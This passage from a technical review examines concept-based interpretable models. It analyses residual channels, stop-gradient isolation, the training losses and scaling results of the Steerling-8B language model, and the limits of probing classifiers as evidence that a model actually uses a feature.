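Adding the first two conditions puts the sum of all four weights above 2t, and adding the last two puts it below 2t, so no such weights exist. The channel overcomes this limit by supplying combinations of digits that the linear predictor can't form. A predictor simple enough for a person to follow can therefore increase a model's reliance on variables that nobody can name. A third kind of model, which applies logical rules to the concepts, also did poorly at first, but it came close to perfect on both accuracy and SIS after Debot and Marra gave it rules from decision trees.

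A linear predictor did much better on CelebA. The most accurate version with the penalty reached 84.75%, and the most accurate one without it reached 84.94%. This 0.19-point difference is the accuracy lost for a modest reduction in reliance, because choosing the most accurate of the penalised models favours weak penalties. It fits the pattern from earlier sections, in which the first improvements in interpretability reduce accuracy only slightly.

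Debot and Marra also compared the weights that the two versions use to predict "young". Many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed units in the channel when there was no penalty, but they belonged to concepts such as grey hair when the penalty was added. A weight's size is only a rough guide to its importance, though, because a weight of 0.1 on a channel unit that varies by 50 has more effect than a weight of 2 on a yes-or-no concept.

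### Why a stop-gradient barely raised the score

One of the designs that Debot and Marra compared with their penalty uses a stop-gradient. They call it "detach", and it follows the incremental residual concept bottleneck model that Chenming Shang and colleagues proposed in 2024. The prediction is the sum of two parts, one computed from the concepts and one from the channel. One loss trains the concept part to predict the target by itself, and another trains the channel. On CelebA, detach raised the SIS only slightly.

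This is expected, because the stop-gradient prevents the channel from changing how the concept part learns but does not limit how often the channel later changes the concept part's answer. A channel trained to correct errors changes the answer each time it corrects one, and the ceiling on the SIS applies to it as to any other channel.

The comparison is not conclusive, for two reasons. First, in their version as Debot and Marra describe it, both parts end in a function whose output lies between 0 and 1, so the channel can raise a score but never lower it. Second, their bottleneck mode still includes the output the channel gives for an average input, whereas the natural comparison for this design would remove the channel's contribution.

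### Isolation

Barbiero and colleagues treat the independence of the concept part as a goal in its own right, which they call isolation. The full prediction is F(c) + r(z), where F predicts from the concepts c and r is the residual. Isolation requires that training the whole model and then removing r gives the same F as removing r first and training F alone, for any number of training steps.

Joint training on the sum doesn't meet this condition. With squared error, the loss is (F + r − y)² and its slope with respect to F is 2(F + r − y). Once r fits the target, this slope is close to zero and F stops learning, even if it has learned almost nothing. Barbiero and colleagues give the two parts separate losses instead:

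for F: L(F(c), y)

for r: L(sg[F(c)] + r(z), y)

The stop-gradient keeps the second loss from changing F's weights, and the first loss doesn't contain r. If the concepts don't depend on r either, F receives the same updates as it would if trained alone, for the same reason that a full block leaves a predictor unchanged.

A small example shows how this divides the prediction between F and the residual. Suppose a film's rating is 2.5 stars, plus 1 for a comedy or minus 1 for a drama, plus 0.5 for a new film or minus 0.5 for an old one. The catalogue again has equal numbers of all four kinds. F has one weight, for genre. The residual's input is an embedding that contains both genre and period, so it has a weight for each. All the weights start at zero, and the 2.5 is fixed. The table shows the weights that gradient descent on squared error converges to.

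| Training | Genre weight in F | Genre weight in r | Period weight in r | Squared error without r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, equal step sizes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Joint, steps for r nine times larger | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| Isolated | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three models predict every rating exactly when r is included. Under joint training, how the genre effect is split between F and r depends only on which part learns faster, so the genre weight in F means very little. Under isolation, F learns the whole genre effect. The genre weight in r rises to about 0.37 early on, while F is still learning, then falls back to zero.

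The residual r learns whatever F can't predict from the training data, so "what the concepts miss" is a slightly loose description of it. If every comedy in the catalogue were new and every drama old, F would learn a genre weight of 1.5 and leave nothing for r, even though a third of that effect comes from the period. The residual can also learn things the concepts contain. If F is linear and the rating depends on the square of a concept, r has to supply the square.

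Barbiero and colleagues also want the full model to respond to an intervention exactly as F does, a property they call consistency. They define it on logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If an intervention raises the logit from F by 1, it must also raise the total logit by 1. This holds automatically in the film example because r depends only on the embedding, so editing the genre doesn't change it.

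Even when a concept has its full effect on the logit, it may barely change the probability if the residual is large. With no residual, raising the logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%. If the residual adds 3, the same intervention raises it from 95% to 98%.

### The language-model experiment

Barbiero and colleagues tested isolation in small language models that share the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but have only four layers. They trained the models on text from the collection that *TinyStories* (2023) introduced to find out how small a model can be and still write coherent English. An automatic procedure from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) labelled the text with 623 concepts. That report describes Steerling-8B, a much larger concept model whose design one of the small models imitates.

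In all four concept models, the layer that turns concepts into words was trained independently, so it learned from the concept labels and not from the model's own concept predictions. The models differ in how they handle the residual. The baseline was an opaque model, one without concepts.

| Model | Residual | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | Not applicable | 4.21 | Baseline |
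| Concept bottleneck | None | 4.92 | More than 10 times the baseline |
| Unconstrained residual | No limits | 9.78 | Within a small factor of the baseline |
| Steerling-like | Training losses encourage isolation and consistency | 6.07 | Within a small factor of the baseline |
| Isolated (ICRM) | Isolation built in, a training loss encourages consistency | 6.02 | Most of the gap closed |

Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so multiplying perplexity by a given factor adds a fixed amount to the loss. A tenfold increase adds 3.3 bits to the loss for each token, the word or word fragment that the model predicts at each step. A twofold increase would add one bit, and a 1.2-fold increase about a quarter of a bit.

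In their abstract, Barbiero and colleagues write that their language models match equivalent opaque ones with no compromise on interpretability. In describing the results, they say only that the residual models "close most of the perplexity gap". These models are also larger than the opaque one. The isolated model has 43% more parameters, and the model with the unconstrained residual has more than twice as many. In principle, an isolated residual could close the gap completely by learning the exact difference between the opaque model's logits and those of F. Any remaining gap would have to come from the size of the residual, what the rest of the network learns, or the length of training (5,000 steps).

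The models also differ in what they guarantee about a concept's causal effect, meaning how much the prediction changes when someone edits the concept. In the bottleneck model, predictions can change only through the concepts. The model with an unconstrained residual doesn't guarantee this, because the residual channel may already supply what the concept would have added. In the Steerling-like and isolated models, a training loss encourages, but doesn't force, each concept to have the effect it would have without the residual.

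Another experiment by Barbiero and colleagues suggests caution about relying on a loss here. They trained a small network with a penalty, applied at a single point in the input space, that required its prediction to depend only on a concept. After about 1,000 epochs, the network met this requirement near that point but not elsewhere, while a network with the requirement built into its structure met it everywhere. A single point is an extreme case, and a loss averaged over a large body of text should generalise better, but it could still fail on text unlike the training data.

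### What a shared backbone does to isolation

Barbiero and colleagues trained the backbone of every language model, the layers that turn text into an embedding, jointly with the rest of the model. Their formula applies the stop-gradient to F(c) but not to the embedding z, which the residual takes as input. Joint training implies that the residual's loss updates the backbone through z. If so, that loss also changes the embedding from which the model computes its concepts.

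The layer that turns concepts into words learns from the concept labels, so neither the backbone nor the residual can affect its weights. But the prediction loss can still change the predicted concepts. In the earlier one-number example, where the concept loss was lowest at z = 1 and the prediction loss at z = 3, equal weights on the two losses would move the shared value to 2. The concept part as a whole, from text to words, therefore doesn't train as it would have alone, and it fails the isolation condition.

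This may do little harm and could even help. A backbone trained only on 623 concept labels may represent the text less well than one that also learns to predict words, and may then predict the concepts less accurately. Leakage is also less of a danger than under ordinary joint training, because a layer trained only on true labels can't learn to use extra information hidden in the concept scores. But the separation is then only partial, so one has to measure how well it works.

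In one such measurement, described earlier, switching off the residual returned perplexity to roughly that of the bottleneck model. If isolation were exact and both runs used the same random numbers, the two perplexities would be identical. A small difference could come from the backbone or from different random numbers. Training both models from the same seed and comparing their predicted concepts would help distinguish these two causes.

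There are several ways to isolate the residual exactly, each with a drawback. The residual can have its own backbone, which roughly doubles the computation. It can use a detached embedding, but then the shared backbone learns only from the concept loss and may discard information the residual needs. The concept and residual parts can also share a frozen, pretrained backbone. Debot and Marra did this on CelebA, where every model started from the fixed embeddings of a pretrained image network, so a shared trainable backbone can't explain why the "detach" design raised the SIS so little there.

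## Blocked and open losses in an 8-billion-parameter language model

The language models in the previous section had fewer than ten million parameters. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has trained a model of similar design, Steerling-8B, that is large enough for benchmark scores to be informative. The company released the weights in February 2026 and described the training that June in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. It was trained with one open interpretability loss and two blocked ones.

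Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. It learns to fill in a random share of tokens hidden from a text, and after training it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. The concept labels come from Atlas, an automatic system that splits the training text into chunks (about 150 tokens each for ordinary web text) and lists the concepts in each chunk. A label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in the chunk, but not at which token.

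### Splitting the hidden state

At each position, the backbone produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers that serves as the shared embedding. An ordinary model takes the dot product of h with a vector W_y for each token y in its vocabulary, which gives that token's logit. Steerling-8B first writes the hidden state as a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The known part is k̂ = Σ k_i K_i. A small network called the known head reads h and gives each of 33,732 named concepts an activation k_i between 0 and 1, and K_i is that concept's learned vector. The unknown part û has the same form, but its 101,196 concepts have no labels and training is free to choose them. The residual ε = h − k̂ − û is whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, each logit is also a sum:

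ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose h = (3, 4), the only active named concept is "comedy", with activation 1 and vector (2, 0), and the unknown part is û = (0.5, 3). The residual is then h − (2, 0) − û = (0.5, 1). For a token with W_y = (1, 0.5), the known part contributes 2 to the logit, the unknown part 2 and the residual 1, for a total of 5.

The sum is exact because the residual ε makes up any difference, so it would still be exact if the concept vectors were random. For the same reason, h̄ equals h. If someone lowers the activation of "comedy" and the software then recomputes ε, the residual grows by the same amount and the logit stays at 5. Editing an activation changes the output only if the residual keeps its old value.

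Guide Labs therefore measures how much the concepts matter with a score it calls concept contribution:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

In the example, the score is 4/5. For Steerling-8B, it averaged 0.876 after the second stage of training. The score counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person could read. Taking absolute values can also inflate the score. If the known part contributed 10, the unknown part −10 and the residual 1, the score would be 0.95, even though the known and unknown parts cancel and the logit equals the residual's contribution.

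### Where the four gradients go

The training loss is the sum

L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

with all weights set to 1. L_LM is the prediction loss, the error in filling in hidden tokens, and the other three are interpretability losses.

The gradient of L_LM reaches the backbone through h. When k̂, û and ε are all present, any change in k̂ produces an opposite change in ε, so h̄ stays the same and the gradient of L_LM with respect to the known head's concepts is zero. L_LM can train these concepts only when something, such as residual dropout, breaks this cancellation. A stop-gradient on û prevents L_LM from training the unknown head.

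L_concept compares the activations with the labels. Since the labels cover whole chunks, it first combines the activations k_t at the chunk's hidden tokens into a probability that the concept appears at least once:

k_chunk = 1 − Π(1 − k_t)

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The same formula gives 0.90 for 75 tokens with an activation of only 0.03 each, so the model can satisfy the label without locating the concept anywhere.

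This is the open loss, and its gradient passes through the known head into the backbone. But L_concept is an average over all 33,732 concepts, so each concept's error has a weight of about 0.00003 in the total. On held-out text, L_concept is 0.002, less than a thousandth of L_LM. A small loss can have a large gradient, but with a λ of 1 this one may well affect the backbone only slightly, which would help explain a small drop in accuracy.

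The same averaging makes 0.002 hard to interpret as a measure of concept detection. If each chunk had ten concepts, a model that gave every concept the same probability of 10/33,732 for any text would have a loss of about 0.0027. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports a more useful figure, an AUROC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts in held-out text.

The other two losses are

L_rec = ‖û − (h − k̂*)‖²

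L_indep = ‖Ψ′Φ‖² / (d²(M − 1))

averaged over hidden tokens in the case of L_rec. Here k̂* is the known part computed from the true labels, so L_rec trains the unknown head to reproduce what the named concepts leave out. Φ and Ψ hold the known and unknown parts for the M hidden tokens in a batch, with their averages subtracted, and d is 4,096. L_indep is low when the two parts don't vary together. It detects only linear dependence, and shrinking û also lowers it. According to the description of the losses, stop-gradients restrict both to the unknown head.

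| Loss | Backbone | Known activations | Known vectors K | Unknown head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Yes | Only when the parts don't add up to h | Only when the parts don't add up to h | No |
| Concept | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reconstruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Independence | No, by the stated design | No | No | Yes |

The concept loss trains the activations but not the vectors K. In the main training run, the direction that stands for "comedy" therefore comes from the prediction loss, which trains that vector according to how adding it changes the predicted words.

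These stop-gradients are not a full block as defined earlier. The proof that a full block leaves the predictor unchanged assumes that predictions don't depend on the interpretation part. In Steerling-8B, û enters the prediction whenever dropout removes some of the residual, so the unknown head alters the gradient that L_LM sends to the backbone. Checking for gradients of None would not detect this, because the dependence is in the forward computation. The training also clips gradients at a norm of 1, which adds a second link between the interpretation part and the predictor if a single norm is computed over all the weights.

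L_indep may not have been fully blocked either. After the main run on 1.2 trillion tokens, Guide Labs trained the model on another 150 billion in a stage it calls mid-training. It then added a second independence term, between the residual and the known part, because the original term no longer put any pressure on what the backbone leaves unexplained. Such pressure presumably requires a gradient that reaches h. The explanation implies that the original term did exert some of this pressure during the main run, which conflicts with the statement that only the unknown head was updated.

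### What an open reconstruction loss would do

L_rec can fall either because the unknown head learns to match h − k̂* or because the backbone changes h so that less remains to be matched. In the example above, where the activation of "comedy" agrees with its label, L_rec is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. Ignoring h's indirect effect on û, the gradient of L_rec with respect to h is twice the residual, or (1, 2). If the loss is open, a gradient step of size 0.1 would move h from (3, 4) to (2.9, 3.8) and shrink the residual to (0.4, 0.8). The token's logit would fall from 5 to 4.8, whether or not it was the right token.

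This is the same pressure that an unshielded AMCF would put on the part of a film that its genres don't explain. It could be severe here because Guide Labs saves memory by storing the unknown vectors as the product of two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 256, which confines û to a 256-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional hidden state. An open L_rec would push the backbone towards hidden states made of labelled concepts plus a point in that subspace. It could also move the vectors K to absorb more of h, regardless of what those vectors are labelled as. L_LM would counteract both changes, but the two losses would then conflict over most of the hidden state.

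An open L_indep also has a shortcut, since it would fall if the known part varied less from token to token, for instance because the concept vectors had shrunk.

### True concepts and residual dropout

Early in training, the known head's predictions are close to random, so training uses teacher forcing, which replaces k̂ with k̂*, the version built from the true labels. The probability of replacement starts at 1, falls to 0.5 by the middle of the main run, and reaches zero during mid-training. While the true concepts are in place, L_LM can't push the activations to carry extra information, which limits leakage. Training similarly replaces the unknown part with h − k̂*.

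Feeding in true concepts reveals information about the tokens the model has to predict, because the labels describe the whole chunk, including those tokens. For example, the label "Mediterranean cuisine" narrows down the missing words. The model doesn't have these labels when it is in use, so the true concepts must be removed before the end of training, both for prediction and for faithful explanations.

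In small test runs described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs compared a final probability of 0.5 with one of zero. Validation loss and benchmark scores were indistinguishable, but a measure of interpretability was much higher at 0.5. A language model rated how well each concept's most favoured tokens matched its label on a scale from 1 to 5, and the score was about 3.7 at 0.5 and 2.6 at zero. The gain survived mid-training, after which the full model scored 3.77 with no true concepts.

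The design also applies dropout to the residual ε, which discourages the model from leaving everything to it. Dropout randomly removes parts of ε during training, at a rate of 0.1 in the main run and 0.3 in mid-training. If it removed the whole residual in the example, the logit would drop from 5 to 4, and training on L_LM could recover the difference by improving the known part.

In a test run with the residual permanently removed, accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 with the residual, and validation loss was higher throughout. However, in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier version of the design without a residual whose learning curves almost overlapped those of ordinary models.

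The 256-dimensional limit might explain the difference. Their description gives each unknown concept its own vector and doesn't mention the compressed form. In another later test run, uncompressed vectors raised concept contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90, so compression does make the model rely more on the residual. A run with neither compression nor a residual would show how much of the loss in capability comes from requiring the model to use concepts and how much comes from compressing the unknown ones.

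Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. That test leaves more than 100,000 unnamed concepts in place, and a stricter test would remove those too.

### The scaling study

To find out what the concept module costs, Guide Labs trained four families of models: autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without concepts. Every family had four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes at each. Within a budget, a larger model sees less text, and a curve through the results gives the best loss that budget can buy. A power law then links the best loss to compute C:

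L* = a C^α

The table gives the fitted exponents with their 90% intervals. It also gives the floor, which is the loss that a second formula predicts with unlimited parameters and data. Losses are in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of base 2.

| Family | Exponent α | Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Predicted floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 12.9% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
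| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 14.9% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 11.5% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 15.3% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Guide Labs concludes that the effect of interpretability is "a small, fixed per-backbone offset". In the technical report, this phrase refers to the exponents. In the company's announcement of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, it becomes a claim about the loss, that models with concepts have the same slope as their counterparts and a small constant gap. The two claims are incompatible, because if the exponents differ by a fixed amount, the ratio between the losses changes steadily as compute grows. The intervals for α don't overlap in either pair, so the slopes differ in these fits.

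The concept models' loss falls faster with compute. Guide Labs attributes their steeper slopes to the fixed concept library, which burdens the smallest models most. It doesn't believe the slopes would hold long enough for a 13-fold increase in compute to close a 5% gap between the diffusion families, after which the interpretable models would be better.

For a hidden state of width d, the library's known concepts need two matrices of d × 33,732 parameters each, and its unknown concepts add about 52 million parameters at any width. The library takes up 89% of the whole model with a 9.2-million-parameter backbone, 12% with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, and 4% in Steerling-8B. This handicaps small concept models more than large ones, so their improvement with scale looks faster than it is. A larger library would raise the share again. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, and at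 Steerling-8B's width, one million known concepts would need 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the entire present model.

Guide Labs plots the gap at equal compute but does not give a number for it. The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" stated in its summary. The ordinary families range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and the concept families from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰. They overlap at only three budgets, which span a factor of ten. The penalty does not appear to grow within that range, but the range is too narrow to show that the penalty stays constant.

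Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest concept run in the study. The formula with a floor predicted a validation loss of 2.61, and the simple power law predicted 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72. The first formula's error of 0.11 nats, or about 12% in perplexity, is good for such a long extrapolation, especially as the interval for the floor runs from 0.14 to 2.47. However, this comparison tests whether results from small concept models predict the loss of a large one. Measuring how much the concepts raise the loss at 8 billion parameters would require an ordinary model trained on the same data, and Guide Labs didn't train one.

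The study also tracked four measures of interpretability, all of which improved with compute. In the full model, concept contribution was 0.876, slightly below the 0.915 predicted from compute. For the independence loss, a fit based on compute alone predicted 2.16, and Guide Labs highlights that the actual value of 1.55 was better. A second fit, which accounts for model size and the amount of text separately and matched the small models more closely, predicted 0.62. The actual loss was two and a half times that prediction, meaning the known and unknown parts were more entangled than the second fit predicted. The independence loss had risen sharply in the last third of the main run, which nothing in the small test runs had indicated.

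### Benchmark scores

Guide Labs compares the model with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and mathematics. The last column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
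| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Steerling-8B scores 6.2 points, or about 11%, below its peers' average of 57.8, close to the "approximately 10%" that Guide Labs gives. It leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 after mid-training on a mixture with more mathematics. Without GSM8K, its average is the lowest in the table.

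LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling-8B, since both are masked diffusion models with 8 billion parameters. LLaDA scores ten points higher with about twice the compute. The two are level on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B does better on two other benchmarks, but LLaDA is far ahead on mathematics and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After both were tuned to follow instructions, LLaDA averaged 54.7 on a different set of six benchmarks, and Steerling-8B averaged 33.6.

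These gaps can't be taken as the accuracy lost to interpretability, because the models differ in their data and the peers' scores come from their own developers' reports, which may have used other test procedures. Guide Labs also attributes part of the shortfall to a mistake unrelated to concepts. Its schedule hid a growing share of the text during the main run, until typically 80% of the tokens were missing, and MMLU accuracy fell by about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training with a gentler schedule and better data raised it from 29.8% to 46.4%. The comparison therefore shows that a model with this design can reach the range of ordinary models from a few years earlier, but it does not show how much better the same training would have done without the concepts.

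### The comparison that is missing

Guide Labs tested seven design choices on models with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. Three are described above (the residual, the true concepts and the compressed vectors). The other four were the block size, the masking schedule, the number of unknown concepts and the substitute for the unknown part. No run removed a stop-gradient, removed the concept loss or changed that loss's weight. The argument above about an open L_rec is therefore a prediction from the equations, and nobody has published a measurement of it at this scale.

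The comparison between families doesn't fill the gap, because adding the module introduces all three interpretability losses, the dropout and the true concepts at once. The four-arm comparison described earlier would need only small changes here. One could train four versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same seeds: one unchanged, one with L_rec open, one with L_concept blocked at h, and one without a concept module.

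One experiment isolates two open losses, though they are meant more for controlling the model than for explaining it. After the main run, adding a concept's vector to the hidden states often failed to make the model write about that concept. For about a third of the less frequent concepts, the activation stayed near zero however strongly the vector was added. Guide Labs therefore inserted short training phases with two new losses, both of which have to change the backbone to work. One raises the concept's activation wherever its vector has been added, and the other raises the probability of words typical of the concept.

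In a trial on 10 billion tokens, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 52.0% without these phases and 51.9% with them. Scores on individual benchmarks rose or fell by up to 1.6 points. A language model's rating of how strongly the target concept appeared rose from 1.21 to 1.24 out of 2, and its rating of the text's quality rose from 0.99 to 1.14. The small differences mean little, because the baseline's scores match those of a run that used a slightly different data mixture than the one Guide Labs names. Still, these open losses did no large harm when applied briefly and late.

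### Other models and outside tests

Estimates of the loss of predictive accuracy vary widely among other language models built around concepts. Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax" and found nearly parallel scaling lines for their earlier design. The "interpretability tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* is far larger. The low estimates come from designs with a channel for unnamed information, as they did among the small models of Barbiero and colleagues. A small loss is less impressive in these designs because the channel makes it easier to achieve.

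Evidence from outside the company is scarce. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B alongside Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary model, by replacing predicted concept activations with chosen values. According to its title, such methods can't correct a language model's errors even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. It describes the 33,732 concepts as medical, but Atlas drew them from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing, so many would have been irrelevant to a medical question. The two models also differ in too many ways for the comparison to measure how much the concept module reduces predictive accuracy.

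Outsiders can run the released model and edit its concepts, but they can't easily repeat its training with different stop-gradients, because the package Guide Labs published contains only the code for using the model.

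## What the explanation loses when the gradient is blocked

Fully blocking the interpretability loss's gradient prevents that loss from making the shared embedding easier to understand. The interpretation part has to describe whatever embedding the prediction loss produces, even if the named concepts fit it poorly. In AMCF, the model's top three genres included the user's favourite for only 41 to 50% of users, and the part of each film that genres can't express (b) stayed in the embedding.

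A more serious objection is that such an explanation shows only that the embedding contains some information, not that the model uses it to predict.

### Presence and use

Suppose each film has the embedding z = (z₁, z₂), where z₁ is 1 for comedies and −1 for dramas, and z₂ is 1 for new films and −1 for old ones. Every user has the vector p = (0, 1), so the model rates new films one star above average and old films one star below. A probe that checks the sign of z₁ correctly identifies every film's genre. But the model multiplies z₁ by zero, so flipping its sign for every film would not change any rating.

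Training on ratings would leave z₁ unchanged, because the gradient of L_pred with respect to z₁ is proportional to p₁, which is zero. The genre information in z₁ could have come from the starting values, for instance if the designer initialised the film vectors from a language model's embeddings of plot summaries.

Correlated features make the problem harder to notice. If three quarters of the comedies are new, the average comedy has the embedding (1, 0.5). An interpretation part that uses this average as its comedy vector will assign each user a preference for comedies of p · ψ = 0.5 stars. Comedies do get higher ratings on average, so this is true as a summary, but it is wrong as an account of the model because changing a film's genre without changing its period leaves the rating the same.

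An open loss doesn't solve this by itself. If z₁ started out random, an open L_int would move it towards 1 for comedies and −1 for dramas, and L_pred would not counteract this because its gradient in that direction is zero. The probe would become perfectly accurate, but the predicted ratings would still not depend on genre. The objection therefore applies to any explanation that the prediction isn't computed from, whether or not the gradient is blocked. A concept bottleneck avoids it by computing the prediction from the concepts, although leakage can then give a concept more information than its name suggests.

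### What a probe's accuracy measures

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that predict parts of speech from the embeddings of ELMo, a language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes to predict those tags, which a probe can only do by memorising which word has which tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random tags.

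| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Random-tag accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large one could have memorised most of its answers. The measure also affects which ELMo layer looks better. With a linear probe, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

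Control tasks can misjudge a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks assume that the representation contains nothing relevant to a random task, which is false when an embedding identifies each word, because the probe can then look up the word's tag. Researchers still use such controls, sometimes with stricter designs. The 50 main probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) all beat controls trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another.

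Even a highly selective probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. The genre probe in the example above needs a single weight and would work on films outside its training set, but the model's predictions don't depend on the genre information it detects.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks retain features that don't help with their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe for tense then reached 82.8% accuracy on one network, where chance was 50%, compared with 82.9% on a network of the same design trained on an equal number of sentences in mixed tenses.

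Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors the networks started with. With randomly initialized vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. In an artificial task, a probe could detect a letter that Ravichander and colleagues had inserted at random, with no relation to the answer. The probe detected it less accurately in smaller networks, which suggests that a short embedding has less room for information that doesn't help the prediction.

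### Removing the feature

One can test whether a model uses a feature by removing it and seeing whether the predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They repeatedly trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's final embeddings and deleted the directions it relied on, until no such classifier could do better than guessing. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

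| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy before (%) | After removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe was 85% accurate at predicting whether a word started a phrase, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but deleting this information did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance. This evidence is limited because they tested only six properties, so only a very strong correlation would have been significant.

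The result for phrases also depends on whether the word being predicted is hidden. In these runs it was visible, which is why BERT's accuracy was so high. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's own training, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore use the information slightly. It may also use it in earlier layers, which a deletion at the last layer can't reveal.

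The largest drops in the table are misleading for a different reason. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-entry embedding, leaving almost nothing. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion. They then tried two more precise methods that delete about one direction per label. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at about 94%. BERT does use grammatical relations, but far less than the original 7.1% suggested. They did not retest phrase boundaries, but the original method's imprecision matters less there because random deletion did hardly any damage.

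### What recent experiments add

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied two-layer networks that had to close nested brackets in the correct order, a task where the right method is known. Probes could decode the depth of nesting from the embeddings, but erasing this information had almost no effect on accuracy. Stopping a closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for cutting a random connection.

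The network did make some use of depth, however. Further interventions indicated that the directions for depth and distance help determine where the network attends. Deleting a feature in one part of the network can miss its use elsewhere, so a null result applies only to the part the experiment changed.

Results for larger models are mixed. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent relations such as "part of France". They subtracted that direction from the model's representation of "Paris", added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model then gave Germany a higher probability. On Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right category for 75% of examples, and the swap succeeded for 56%, compared with 0.14% for random changes of the same size. On Qwen3 14B, the directions for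 organisms were 80% accurate, but only 12% of swaps worked.

Directions that a probe can read often affect the output, but the probe's accuracy doesn't reliably predict which ones will. A failed swap might also mean that the method found the wrong direction. A successful swap shows that the direction can change the output, but not that the model depends on it for ordinary inputs.

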